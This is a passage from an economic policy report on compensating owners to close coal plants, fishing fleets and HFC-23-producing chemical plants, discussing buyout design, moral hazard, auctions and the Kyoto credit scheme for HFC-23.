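The price per tonne is similar to recent EU carbon prices, which the researchers take as a sign that compensation is a rational policy. But under a carbon price polluters pay the government, whereas under these schemes the public pays to end the pollution.

China and India have the world's largest coal fleets, and neither has pledged to end coal power. Nacke and colleagues estimated the cost of similar compensation in each country by assuming a payment of $37.50 for every tonne of emissions it would need to avoid.

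| | Emissions avoided, 2°C limit (billion tonnes) | Compensation, 2°C limit | Compensation, 1.5°C limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 43 | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| India | 21 | $0.8 trillion | $1.0 trillion |

The annual cost would roughly equal the $176 billion in development aid that governments gave worldwide in 2021. For the 2°C limit alone, the uncertainty range for the two countries together is $1.9 trillion to $6.1 trillion. This range may be too narrow, because the estimate applies a price drawn mostly from a few countries to about 11 times the emissions that all existing pledges would avoid. State-owned companies run most of China's coal plants, and the government might be able to close those for much less than $37.50 a tonne.

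### When owners went unpaid

The title of the study calls compensation "necessary", but its evidence cannot show that. A large coal industry makes closure more expensive and also gives owners and miners more power to demand money, so ambition and payment would rise together even if some governments paid more than they had to. The sample also leaves out countries where the coal industry prevented any pledge, and it would be most useful to know whether an offer of money could have changed the outcome there.

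RWE offers a closer comparison because it faced closures in both Germany and the Netherlands at about the same time. But its German plants were tied to its own mines and the jobs there, while its Dutch plants burned imported coal. The Netherlands had no coal-mining regions left, whereas Germany was paying to avoid conflict in its mining regions as well as to gain RWE's consent.

Falling profits made it easier for Britain to close coal plants without payment. Most of the plants were old, and the carbon tax made them steadily less competitive. Falling profits matter less in the Dutch case, because the court refused compensation without accepting that coal would become unprofitable.

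Long notice helped the Dutch government avoid paying Uniper, which had ten years to prepare for closure. The government did pay Vattenfall, which had to close abruptly. Notice gives an owner time to earn back its investment and find another use for the site. Governments may still pay after giving long notice, as Alberta did after giving 15 years.

The owners' legal claims were also weak. Dutch ministers had attached climate conditions to new coal plants before Uniper invested, and those conditions did more to defeat its claim than anything the government did afterwards. Such warnings cost a government very little, but they have to come before the investment.

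## Buying out fishing fleets

Owners who stay in a fishery can gain so much when others leave that they have sometimes agreed to pay for the buyouts themselves. Coal companies that close a plant, by contrast, expect the public to compensate them, and nobody asks their competitors to contribute. Fishing boat buyouts also have a longer record than coal plant buyouts, and much of the fishing capacity that governments bought out later returned.

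### Why a fishery fills up with boats

In an open fishery, anyone with a boat may fish. Suppose 30 boats work a bay. Each lands fish worth $70,000 a year and costs $40,000 to run, including pay for the owner and crew. The $30,000 profit attracts newcomers, who mostly catch fish that the others would have caught. With 60 boats, each lands only $40,000 worth of fish a year and nobody makes a profit. The total catch is now worth $2.4 million a year, up from $2.1 million, but the cost of catching it has doubled from $1.2 million to $2.4 million.

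A limit on the total catch can protect the fish, but it doesn't protect the fleet's profits. Everyone has to stop once the fleet reaches the limit, so each owner buys a bigger engine or better gear to catch the fish first. GAO's *Entry of Fishermen Limits Benefits of Buyback Programs* (2000), a report by congressional auditors on three American buyouts, calls this the "race to fish". An oversized fleet also makes it harder to keep the limit low. The European Court of Auditors' *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011) says overcapacity in Europe put pressure on ministers, who often set catch limits above the levels that scientists advised.

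A buyout in the example would pay the owners of 30 of the 60 boats to leave. These owners make no profit, so they should accept little more than their boats would fetch elsewhere. The 30 who stay would gain $900,000 a year in total, or $30,000 per boat. But if outsiders can still enter, that profit will attract them as it did before, and the bay will fill up again.

### Vessel, licence and catch history

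A government can buy a fishing vessel, the licence to fish, or the catch history, which is the record of what the vessel has landed. Catch history is valuable because regulators often use it to divide up future quotas.

If a government buys only the vessel or only the licence, the owner can keep fishing by putting the licence on another vessel or taking the vessel elsewhere. Washington State spent about $14 million between 1995 and 1998 on 827 salmon permits but left the boats with their owners, some of whom went on fishing in waters managed by other states. In New England, the federal government bought vessels and all their federal permits. On the West Coast in 2003, it also bought the catch history.

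E Magazine's *High and Dry* reports the economist John Gates's argument that buyouts protect fish only if the amount of fishing falls along with the number of boats. A scheme that scraps boats but leaves their fishing rights available for others to use is unlikely to reduce fishing.

### From application to scrapyard

A buyout begins with rules on who may apply. These should exclude boats that have already stopped fishing, since paying for them achieves nothing. Spain, for example, required a boat to have fished for at least 90 days in each of the previous two years, or 120 days in the previous year.

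Most of the EU countries that the Court of Auditors examined set the buyout price as a fixed amount plus a rate for each unit of gross tonnage (GT), a measure of a ship's enclosed volume. In France, this came to about €112,000 for a boat of 10 GT and €457,000 for one of 100 GT. Such a scale is simple and transparent, but it pays the same for two boats of equal size even if one lands a very valuable catch of cod and the other lands hardly any.

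The alternative is a reverse auction, for which the government needs a way to rank the bids. On the West Coast, it divided each bid by the average value of the boat's annual landings in its three best years between 1998 and 2001. A $600,000 bid for a boat that had landed $300,000 of fish a year would score 2, while a $300,000 bid for a boat that had landed $100,000 a year would score 3. The first bid would be better value, despite being twice as high. Germany's coal auctions similarly favoured plants that offered the largest cuts in carbon dioxide per euro.

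After buying a boat, the government has to make sure it never fishes again. In 1998 and 1999, the US government bought nine factory trawlers, which catch fish and process them on board, from the Bering Sea fleet off Alaska. Eight were scrapped, and the ninth lost the right to fish in American waters.

Taxpayers finance most buyouts, but the remaining fleet can also borrow the money and repay it from a fee on its catch. In 2005, owners of Alaskan crab boats borrowed $97 million to retire 25 vessels. Buying out the Bering Sea trawlers cost $90 million, of which pollock fishermen borrowed $75 million. They finished repaying the loan in February 2020, after paying $72.3 million in interest, according to NOAA Fisheries' *American Fisheries Act Pollock Buyback Program*.

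An industry that can expect public money has little reason to borrow for a buyout. *Fisheries Buybacks*, a 2007 book edited by Curtis and Squires, reports that Norwegian boat owners shelved a preliminary plan to finance their own buyout once they learned that the authorities were prepared to pay. The book calls its evidence for this anecdotal.

### The US West Coast: a buyout on credit

The West Coast groundfish fishery catches sole, sablefish, rockfish and other species that mostly live near the seabed. The US government declared the fishery an economic disaster in 2000. In 2003 the government bought 91 trawlers and 239 permits for $45,662,471, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*. That was about $500,000 per boat.

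Congress contributed $10 million and lent the industry the rest for 30 years. Groundfish fishermen owed $28.4 million of the loan, at 6.97% interest, and were to repay it through a 5% fee on the value of their landings. Crab and shrimp fishermen owed the other $7.2 million, because many of the 91 boats had competed with them too. The industry voted on the plan after the auction, when it knew which boats would be bought out and at what price, and more than 85% voted in favour.

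*Can vessel buybacks pay off* (Holland, Steiner and Warlick, 2017) examines what the remaining owners gained from the buyback they paid for. The departing boats had accounted for roughly 40% of the catch of many species, including 41% of northern sablefish and 43% of petrale sole, but only 6% of Pacific whiting, which is caught in huge volumes in open water. In 2003, regulators announced that later catches would not count towards any future individual quotas, which removed the incentive to fish harder to claim a bigger share. When quotas began in 2011, the remaining owners received the departed boats' share for free.

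The debt grew at first. Interest started in March 2004, but the government had no system for collecting the fee until September 2005, according to Saving Seafood (2020), a news service. The delay added about $4 million to the loan. For several years after that, the fee covered little more than the interest, so by 2011 groundfish fishermen owed $32.5 million, more than they had borrowed.

In 2014, Congress passed a law to let West Coast fishermen refinance their federal buyback loan at a lower rate, according to EDF's *Congress Passes Legislation to Help West Coast Fishermen* (2014). But the rules proposed by NMFS (2015), the federal fisheries agency, also required an appropriation from Congress and a vote in each fishery. The original loan, at nearly 7%, was still in place when Congress ordered a different remedy, according to Monterey Bay Fisheries Trust's *West Coast fishermen score a big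 win with federal buyback loan relief*. The agency had to calculate how much the delay had cost, including compound interest, and deduct it from the debt, which reduced the debt by $5.9 million in August 2020.

By March 2023 the groundfish fishermen still owed $9.8 million on their buyback loan, while the crab and shrimp fishermen had fully repaid theirs (NOAA Fisheries, *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program Sub-loan Balances*, 2023). In January 2025 NOAA Fisheries cut the fee from 3.5% to 2.25% because the higher rate would have collected more than the loan required.

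Holland and his co-authors estimated the value of the extra quota from the prices fishermen paid each other for the right to catch a pound of fish that year. The table compares this value with the fees, both as annual averages for 2011 to 2014.

| Fishery | Value of the extra quota ($ million) | Fees paid ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific whiting | 0.57 | 1.87 |
| Other groundfish | 3.51 | 1.44 |
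| Total | 4.08 | 3.31 |

The fleet as a whole gained more than it paid on this measure, but whiting fishermen paid more than three times what they gained. The buyout had removed few of their competitors, yet the fee applied to everything they landed. Because the fee was charged on landings, owners who sold their extra quota instead of fishing it paid nothing, while newcomers who had received none of it paid in full. Holland and colleagues suggest charging quota owners instead, which would match the cost more closely to the benefit.

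A stricter measure is the profit from the extra quota after deducting a share of the boats' fixed costs, such as maintenance and gear. This profit averaged $2.4 million a year, less than the fees. That was about enough to repay the original loan in equal instalments over 30 years, but not the larger debt that resulted from the delay. Much of the quota was also worthless, because the fleet was catching far less of most species than it was allowed to. Fishermen used 31% of the quota for Dover sole, for instance, and 2.5% for English sole.

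Boats that fished for groundfish other than whiting earned an average profit of $26,800 in 2009 and 2010, and $58,400 over the next four years. Their number fell from 119 in 2009 to 83 in 2014, which spread the fixed costs over fewer vessels. Profits improved after the quotas were introduced, so the buyout cannot explain all of the increase, and the study did not estimate what would have happened without either measure. The buyout does show that an industry can pay most of the cost of shrinking itself, provided that those who stay can be sure of keeping the fish.

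### Australia's tender

In November 2005, the Australian government announced an A$220 million package for its fisheries. It set aside up to A$149 million to buy fishing concessions (permits and other rights to fish), mainly in four fisheries where stocks were overfished or at risk. Another A$50 million was for businesses and people affected by the buyout or by new fishing rules. The government also gave its fisheries regulator A$15 million to make up for an expected loss of licence fee income.

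Owners of fishing concessions submitted 875 tenders in two rounds in 2006. The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Buyback Component of the Securing our Fishing Future* found that more than 400 contained errors or needed clarification. The government accepted 292 tenders, at prices between A$6,000 and A$9.6 million. It spent A$148.7 million and retired more than 550 concessions, about a third of the total.

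Many owners offered concessions in several fisheries for a single price, which made the tenders hard to compare. The government's economics bureau, ABARE, wrote a computer program to find the combination of tenders that would retire the most concessions within the budget. The program could divide an owner's total price among the concessions in whatever way made the best use of the money. Suppose an owner asked A$300,000 for two permits, valuing one at A$200,000 and the other at A$100,000. The program might count them as A$150,000 each. The owner would still receive A$300,000, but nobody had explained to the bidders how the program divided their prices, and they assumed that the government had paid the price listed for each permit.

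ABARE also changed the program's settings to make it run faster, which caused mistakes. A later check found that the government had bought one tender it should have rejected and missed three it should have accepted, which it then bought. A more serious problem was the decision to keep buying in fisheries that had already met their targets, at up to 10% above the highest price paid so far. The government spent almost A$14 million on extra concessions in the eastern tuna fishery, although nobody had analysed whether the money would achieve more elsewhere.

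The buyout exceeded its targets in three of the four main fisheries. In the fourth, the Bass Strait scallop fishery, the government wanted to buy 122 packages of concessions but bought only 22. It had set a secret maximum of A$110,000 per package for the second round, without recording why, and most owners wanted considerably more. The fishery had been closed since 2006, so the owners were holding out for the value of scallops they might one day be allowed to catch.

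Profits improved in three of the main fisheries, according to an ABARE study covered in FiskerForum's *Commonwealth fisheries on up front* (2010). The Fish Site, a trade publication, later reported that average returns in the south-eastern fishery were at their highest since surveys began in the mid-1990s. ABARE was not disinterested, since it had written the program that selected the tenders. Australia also introduced stricter catch policies at about the same time, so the buyout may explain only part of the improvement. In *Mixed messages*, Minnegal and Dwyer (2008) argued that the programme's aims were ambiguous, its process flawed, and its benefits to fish and fishermen doubtful.

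### What Europe's auditors found

The EU set aside €1.2 billion for adapting its fishing fleets between 2007 and 2013, including aid for scrapping boats. When a boat left the fleet with public aid, the ceiling on the total size of its country's fleet fell, so that the owner could not simply replace it.

The fishing fleets of the 12 countries that made up the EU in 1992 lost 29% of their tonnage and engine power by 2008. But better technology made each boat an estimated 3% more effective every year, or about 60% over the 16 years. The European Court of Auditors concluded from this estimate that the fleets' ability to catch fish had grown by 14%, since 71% of the original capacity, made 1.6 times as effective, comes to about 114%.

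The estimate is rough because it applies one rate of progress to very different boats. The auditors' inspections of individual cases are harder to dispute. Of the 30 projects they examined in France, Spain and England, five had paid for boats that were already inactive. One Spanish owner received €1.6 million for a boat disabled by a fire nine months before the application. The boat met the days-at-sea requirement because it had been fishing before the fire. Five of the ten French projects were part of schemes to protect cod, but cod had made up only 0.1% to 1.4% of the catch for four of those five boats.

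Scrapping a boat did not reduce its country's quota. Denmark and Spain let some sellers transfer their fishing rights to other boats or other fishermen, so an owner could sell the rights to a colleague after the government had paid for the vessel. The aid rates did not reflect this extra income.

In response to the high fuel prices of 2008, Denmark paid to scrap 34 boats and required the owners to invest at least as much as they had received in modernising other boats or acquiring new ones. The aid helped to finance six newly built vessels and four imported ones. The Danish authorities reported a 43% cut in capacity, but their starting figure included unused rights to own boats. The tonnage of the actual boats rose from 5,742 to 6,639. France claimed a 33% cut under a similar scheme, although most of the tonnage it scrapped came from boats already accepted for scrapping under earlier programmes.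 The auditors put the real cut at 6%.

European governments still pay owners to scrap fishing vessels. After Brexit reduced its fishing opportunities, Ireland accepted offers to scrap 42 vessels at a cost of about €63 million, according to FiskerForum's *Below target uptake for Irish scrapping scheme*. These vessels made up 84% of the tonnage Ireland wanted to remove. SeafoodSource's *Vessel decommissioning schemes are double-edged sword for EU members, fishers* reports that the EU fleet lost over 6,000 vessels between 2013 and 2021, but that parts of it remain too large for the fish available. The share of stocks fished at sustainable levels rose from 50% in 2014 to 63% in 2022, according to Baird Maritime's *Decade of EU fisheries policy shows mixed results for stocks*, though scrapping is only one of several possible reasons.

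### How removed capacity comes back

Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates (1999) surveyed buyouts around the world in *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work* and concluded that they were generally ineffective at solving the problems they were meant to address. Good design could improve the results, but many schemes did not change the incentive to catch more fish.

An owner who earns little from a boat will accept a low price for it, and one with an idle licence will accept almost any price. The government may therefore buy out many boats but reduce fishing very little.

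In 2021 a public fund reserved €10 million to buy out shrimp-trawling licences in the Dutch part of the Wadden Sea, a shallow coastal sea. Owners sold 19 of the 89 licences. Hamon, Giesbers and colleagues (2023), in *Decommissioning of Wadden Sea shrimp fishing licences*, found that six of the 19 had not been used there since at least 2020. The boats with the 19 licences had together done 16% of the shrimp fishing in the area and landed 12% of the catch.

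The remaining boats more than made up for the lost fishing time. In the four years before the buyout, an average of 85 boats fished 3,160 days a year in total. In the year after it, 68 boats fished 3,215 days. High shrimp prices might have encouraged more fishing anyway, so Hamon and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate how much fishing there would have been without the buyout. The estimate was not significantly different from the amount they observed. The buyout did limit the fleet in the longer term, because the government will not issue new licences and no more than 70 boats can now fish there at once. Fishermen expected another round to have more effect because the least active owners had already left.

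Owners can also make their boats more powerful, which economists call "capital stuffing". The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* warns that this can cancel the benefits of a buyout even when nobody new can enter the fishery. Owners may respond to a limit on boat length by fitting stronger engines, or to a limit on engine power by buying better equipment for finding fish.

If a government buys out fishing boats but leaves idle permits in circulation, the holders of those permits can start fishing and replace much of the capacity it removed. This happened in New England, where the US government spent $24.4 million between 1995 and 1998 to buy out 79 boats that had caught 19% of the region's groundfish. No one could get a new permit, but 691 of the 1,763 existing permits had not been used to land any groundfish in 1996. Over the next two years, 62 previously inactive boats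 began catching groundfish. Together they had more than two-thirds of the potential fishing power of the 79 boats that had left, as measured by their length, tonnage and engines.

GAO interviewed 54 of the 73 people who had sold boats, and nine had used the money to buy another boat and return to groundfish. Twenty-six were still working in the fishery in some capacity, and only six had retired. Nine worked mainly as lobster fishermen, although lobster was also overfished in much of the region. The programme was also meant as economic relief and did not require sellers to stop fishing.

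By 1998, about 85% of the reduction in the catch remained. The newly active boats caught only about a tenth as much groundfish as the 79 bought-out boats had, and sellers who returned to fishing added another twentieth. But these boats could fish far more than they did, and hundreds of unused permits remained. Washington's salmon permits stayed retired because few people wanted to return after the catch had fallen by 40% and while prices were weak.

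### Buyouts with catch rights and without

An individual quota removes much of the reason to rebuild a fleet. An owner entitled to 40 tonnes of fish gains nothing by buying a faster boat to catch them before someone else does. To catch 60 tonnes, the owner needs another owner to give up 20.

The Bering Sea buyout removed 9 of the fleet's 30 factory trawlers. Those nine had taken about 10% of the fleet's catch. The law barred other trawlers from entering except as replacements, and the owners of the remaining 21 formed a cooperative that guaranteed each member a share of the fish. They then voluntarily withdrew four more trawlers because they could catch the same amount with fewer ships.

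| Buyout | What it removed | Rules afterwards | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England, 1995–98 | 79 boats with 19% of the catch | No new permits, but idle ones stayed valid and sellers could return | 62 inactive boats started fishing |
| Bering Sea pollock, 1998–99 | 9 trawlers with 10% of the catch | Closed entry and guaranteed shares | Owners withdrew 4 more trawlers |
| US West Coast, 2003 | 91 boats with about 40% of the catch of many species | Limited permits, then individual quotas from 2011 | Fleet continued to shrink |
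| Wadden Sea, 2021 | 19 licences with 16% of the fishing effort | No new licences, but remaining boats could fish more | Fishing effort unchanged after a year |

The pattern fits the theory, but four cases are too few to prove it. The owners of 21 factory trawlers can agree on how to share the fish much more easily than the holders of more than 1,700 permits can. Fisheries that manage to introduce catch rights may be the ones where a buyout would have worked best anyway. Still, Australia's south-eastern trawl fishery, which already had individual quotas, kept its efficiency gains after a buyout in 1997.

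A government might not need a buyout if catch rights work well. Denmark cut the tonnage of its fleet by 27% between 2003 and 2009, mostly without scrapping aid, after letting most owners trade their quotas. Owners who wanted to expand bought out the others at their own expense.

Holland, Steiner and Warlick give two reasons why a buyout on the West Coast may still have been useful. First, banks are reluctant to lend the full price of a quota, so without the federal loan, large companies might have bought most of the quota. Second, the buyout reduced the fleet eight years before the quotas took effect. They cite a 2010 review by the economist Dale Squires, who argued that restored profits had given the industry "breathing room" to consider further reform.

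In Australia's northern prawn fishery, payment depended on the industry agreeing to move to individual quotas. This buyout comes closest to the side payments used in other industries, because the money paid for consent to a lasting restriction as well as for the boats of those who wanted to leave.

No single government can close a fishery that several countries share. *Buybacks in Fisheries*, a paper on international buyouts, reports that when Italy bought out some of its fleet, other states expanded theirs. A joint buyout of longliners, which fish with long lines of baited hooks, was more successful, but it would have achieved more if other countries had joined.

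## How the prospect of payment changes behaviour

Buyouts also affect owners who have not yet received an offer. A fisherman who expects the government to buy boats next year has a reason to keep an old one afloat, or even to get a second. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to behave differently when someone else will bear the loss.

### Insurance against a ban

Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and would earn 130 over its life, but there is a 40% chance that the government will ban its product before it earns anything. On average the factory will earn 60% of 130, or 78, so a careful investor won't build it. If the government promises to replace all lost earnings, the investor receives 130 with or without a ban, and so builds the factory. The investor gains 30, but taxpayers can expect to pay 40% of 130, or 52, leaving society 22 worse off on average.

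| Compensation after a ban | Investor's average return | Does the investor build? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78 | No |
| 40% of lost earnings (52) | 98.8 | No |
| The cost of the factory (100) | 118 | Yes |
| All lost earnings (130) | 130 | Yes |

*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) analysed how the prospect of payment affects owners whose land the government might take for a public project. If the government's decision does not depend on how owners use their land, paying them nothing is efficient, but paying them in full is not. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) extended the argument to changes in government policy generally. It treats the risk that a government will change the rules as much like the risk that customers will change their minds, which governments normally leave investors to deal with.

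In the formal model in Kaplow's *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, the same conclusion applies to exempting existing plants and phasing in new rules, because these also shield investors from the effects of their own choices. By this reasoning, even the ten years' notice that the Netherlands gave Uniper was a form of insurance.

The case against compensation is weaker when an owner's investment can influence the government's decision. Blume and his co-authors found that neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient in this situation. For example, a government might ban a factory only if the factory's harm exceeds the value that a ban would destroy. An owner who expects no compensation could then protect a small factory by enlarging it until it is too valuable to close. Full compensation removes this motive, but it again encourages the owner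 to build too much, because the owner would lose nothing from a ban.

Miceli (2007) argues in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* that the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest. But in his model the landowners themselves authorise the government to acquire land. This assumption fits a town voting on a new road better than a chemical company that expects the rest of the country to pay.

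One remedy is to pay only part of the loss. In the example, the investor will not build the factory as long as the expected compensation is below 55, or about 42% of lost earnings. But someone who has already built the factory and can block the ban will not agree to give up 130 in earnings for a payment of 55.

Another remedy is an early cut-off date. The government can compensate existing factories in full without encouraging new ones if it announces that nothing built from today will qualify. The announcement has to come before investors start to expect payment. The ozone fund's cut-off for HFC factories came more than three years too late. Investors must also believe the government will stick to the date.

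### A fleet that grows because of the buyout

Critics of fishing buyouts usually complain that boats come back afterwards. In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) extended this criticism by modelling what happens when owners expect a buyout.

In an invented example, with all amounts in today's money, a fishing boat costs $300,000. Over its life it earns $600,000, minus $5,000 for every boat in the fleet, because the boats compete for the same fish. Owners keep adding boats until there are 60, when each earns exactly what it cost.

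Now suppose owners expect a buyout to make each of them $100,000 better off, because those who sell will get a generous price and those who stay will have fewer competitors. A boat is then worth buying even if it earns only $200,000 from fishing, so the fleet grows to 80. A government that wants to leave 30 boats in the fishery has to buy 50 instead of 30, and the public pays for 20 extra boats that owners bought only because they expected the buyout. The owners gain nothing overall, because overcrowding reduces their earnings from fishing by as much as the buyout brings in.

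The government could prevent this by promising never to hold a buyout, but the promise is hard to believe because owners know that once there are too many boats, a buyout may be the best policy available. Economists call this a time consistency problem: the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. A follow-up paper, *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, concluded that tradable catch quotas could not be relied on to solve the problem completely.

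The model shows what can happen, but it is hard to tell how often owners have actually bought boats in the hope of a buyout, because fleets also grow when fish prices rise or fuel gets cheaper. The Norwegian owners, at least, were paying attention to what the government might do, since they dropped their own buyout plan when public money became available.

### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

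Some chemical companies produced more of a hazard because they could earn money by destroying it. The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Polluters in rich countries could buy these credits to meet their own obligations.

Factories that make HCFC-22, which is used in air conditioners and to make Teflon, also produce HFC-23 as waste. The scheme treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory received 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed. River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce* put the value of those credits at around $140,000, or 70 times the cost of burning the gas. Chinese government figures in Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far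 Higher Levels* give a higher cost of $5,000 to $9,000 a tonne, but the credits were still worth at least 15 times that.

A hypothetical factory that makes 20,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year might also produce 3% of that amount, or 600 tonnes, of HFC-23. At $140,000 a tonne, credits for destroying this gas would bring in $84 million a year. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) puts the cost of an incinerator at about $13.6 million, which the factory would recover in two months before tax. China taxed the credit revenue at 65%, which would still leave the factory $29 million a year. Every eligible plant joined the scheme. Öko-Institut had warned in 2005 that the credits could be worth more than the cost of making the HCFC-22.

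The scheme's regulators tried to prevent abuse by limiting each plant's credits. They took its highest annual output of HCFC-22 in a set of baseline years and multiplied that by its lowest rate of waste, or by 3% if that was lower. They also excluded new plants so, contrary to popular belief, companies did not build factories to collect the credits. But the scheme for HFC-23 became public in 2003 and the baseline years ran until the end of 2004, so managers had a year or more in which making extra waste would raise their future income. Munnings and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Michael Wara with evidence that plants did this.

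Plants still adjusted their output to the credits despite the limits. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked*, many plants produced exactly the amount that qualified for credits. One plant stopped making HCFC-22 while it was ineligible for credits and started again when it became eligible. Carbon Market Watch (2010) noted that the limit was generous because it was based on a plant's best year and took account of its past CFC production.

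Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports research by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss on Russian plants that earned credits under a different part of the Kyoto Protocol for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas. These plants' output of the waste gases also rose sharply between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

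Munnings and colleagues nevertheless argue that the Clean Development Mechanism's HFC-23 projects probably did not increase emissions overall. Baselines stayed fixed while the industry grew, so many plants had to destroy some gas without receiving credits. In their central estimate for 12 projects, plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not otherwise have emitted. The 5,941 tonnes they destroyed without receiving credits roughly offset this amount.

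This estimate depends on how much HFC-23 the plants would have produced without the scheme, and the central projection is based on one expert's opinion. Under other assumptions, the scheme's effect ranged from raising emissions by the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to cutting them by 503 million. Even if the scheme had no effect on emissions, buyers paid far more than it cost to destroy the gas.

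The credits also interfered with the ozone treaty, which restricts HCFC-22. *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the American environmental group NRDC, argues that the credits subsidised surplus HCFC-22 and lowered its price, which gave the industries that used it less reason to switch.

In November 2011 the scheme's board cut the credits by two-thirds. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) objected that plants still had an incentive to overproduce. At the earlier price, a tonne would still have earned about $47,000. The European Union stopped companies in its carbon market from using these credits after April 2013.

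Paying only for the incinerator and its running costs would have removed most of the profit from making extra waste. The drawback, according to Munnings and colleagues, is that someone has to provide the money, whereas the credits attracted private buyers. They also suggest setting baselines before announcing a scheme, or using a standard baseline for all plants. A standard baseline is harder to manipulate, but it will be too generous to some plants and too strict for others.

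### What only the owner knows

An owner can also gain by exaggerating a plant's future earnings, without changing anything at the plant. Two of the HFC-23 plants, one in China and one in Mexico, cut their monthly output by more than three-quarters once they reached their limit for credits. Without the scheme, they might have had little reason to operate, though Munnings and colleagues think they would probably have produced some HFC-23.

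An auction can give owners a reason to reveal their true losses. Suppose five owners would lose 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 by closing their plants, and the government wants to close three. It promises to pay each of the three lowest bidders the amount of the lowest losing bid. If everyone bids honestly, the price is 40. The owner who would lose 30 gains nothing by bidding 35, because the price is still 40. If that owner bids 45, they lose the auction and miss a profit of 10. Bidding honestly is therefore the best strategy. However, the government pays a total of 120 for closures that cost the owners 60.

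Germany's coal auctions paid each winner the amount it had bid. Under that rule, owners try to guess how much they can ask for without losing the auction, so their bids are only a rough guide to what closing would cost them.

Neither kind of auction works well when there are too few bidders, as there were in Germany's later rounds. Problems also arise when one company owns several plants. In the example, a company that owns the plants with losses of 30 and 40 could bid 49 for the second. It would not sell that plant, but it would raise the price for the first from 40 to 49.

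In Germany, a falling maximum price and the threat of unpaid closure held bids down even when competition was weak. But that threat does not work on an owner who can block unpaid closure. The government also has to guess a sensible maximum, and if it guesses too low, hardly anyone may sell, as happened with scallop permits in Australia.

### When neither side trusts the other

According to the Coase theorem, people who harm one another will bargain to an efficient outcome if their rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. The political version predicts that governments and powerful groups will also agree on efficient policies, whoever holds power. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that such bargains often fail because no outside authority can force those in power to keep their promises.

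Suppose a company agrees to close its plants in return for 10 a year for five years. Once the plants are gone, it can no longer withhold output or mobilise its workforce. After the first payment, a new government could save 40 by cancelling the rest. If the company foresees this, it will demand all 50 in advance. The government may then fear that the company will take the money and keep its plants running. Neither wants to go first, even though both would prefer the deal to no deal.

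*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves to a promise, even if the bargain required some of them to give up power. The experiment supports the theory, but laboratory players do not face elections or lose their industry.

Paying in instalments after each inspection limits what either side can lose. The ozone fund paid this way to close CFC plants in China and India. A contract that courts or arbitrators can enforce protects the company further. But inspectors have to be able to see what is happening, and after the last instalment the government has no more money to withhold.

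The credits that paid plants to destroy HFC-23 ended by 2014, and NRDC's *New Science Highlights a Curious Case of HFC-23* suggests that some plants then stopped running their incinerators. India allowed its producers to release the gas until October 2016, when it ordered them to burn it. China reported that it had eliminated 98% of its HFC-23 emissions in 2017.

*Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) compared these reports with atmospheric measurements. The reports implied global emissions of about 2,400 tonnes in 2017, but the measurements implied about 14,900 tonnes, rising to a record 15,900 in 2018. Either plants had not made the reported cuts, or someone was making large amounts of HCFC-22 in secret. According to Inside Climate News, emissions had fallen to 14,000 tonnes by 2023, still about five times what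 countries reported.

Most of these plants already had incinerators. Running one is a very cheap way to protect the climate, at 30 to 60 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, but a company saves money by switching the incinerator off if nobody pays for its use or checks that it is running.

Destroying equipment is a stronger safeguard when the aim is to end an activity. A scrapped trawler cannot go back to sea, and nobody has to keep paying its owner to stay in port. But people still know how to build new equipment, and the workshops that resumed CFC-11 production did not need the old plants. Destruction also does not help when safety depends on keeping equipment running, as it does with incinerators. Keeping it running takes continuing payments or a law that inspectors enforce.

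### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

Unlike boats and factories, coal and oil deposits cannot be built. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) proposes that countries worried about climate change should buy deposits abroad and leave them unused.

The proposal addresses leakage, the rise in emissions elsewhere when one group of countries cuts its own. If the group burns less coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more, and if it mines less, the price rises and they mine more. Most estimates of leakage Harstad cites range from 5% to 25% of the original cut.

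Harstad's solution is to buy the deposits that are barely profitable to mine. Suppose coal will sell for $70 a tonne once the policy is in place, and each tonne burned does $20 of harm to the group. A foreign deposit that costs $65 a tonne to mine would earn its owner $5 a tonne, so the owner should accept anything above $5, and the group should be willing to pay up to $20. A deposit that costs $40 to mine would earn $30 a tonne, which is more than the harm, so the group would not buy it.

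The group therefore buys every foreign deposit that costs between $50 and $70 a tonne to mine, including some that were unprofitable before the policy raised the price. The group can then reduce its own mining without prompting other countries to mine more, because their remaining deposits are either already in use or too expensive. Since the group no longer needs to tax its own consumption, fuel costs the same everywhere and factories have no reason to move abroad. In the model, the outcome is as good as if every country had joined the agreement.

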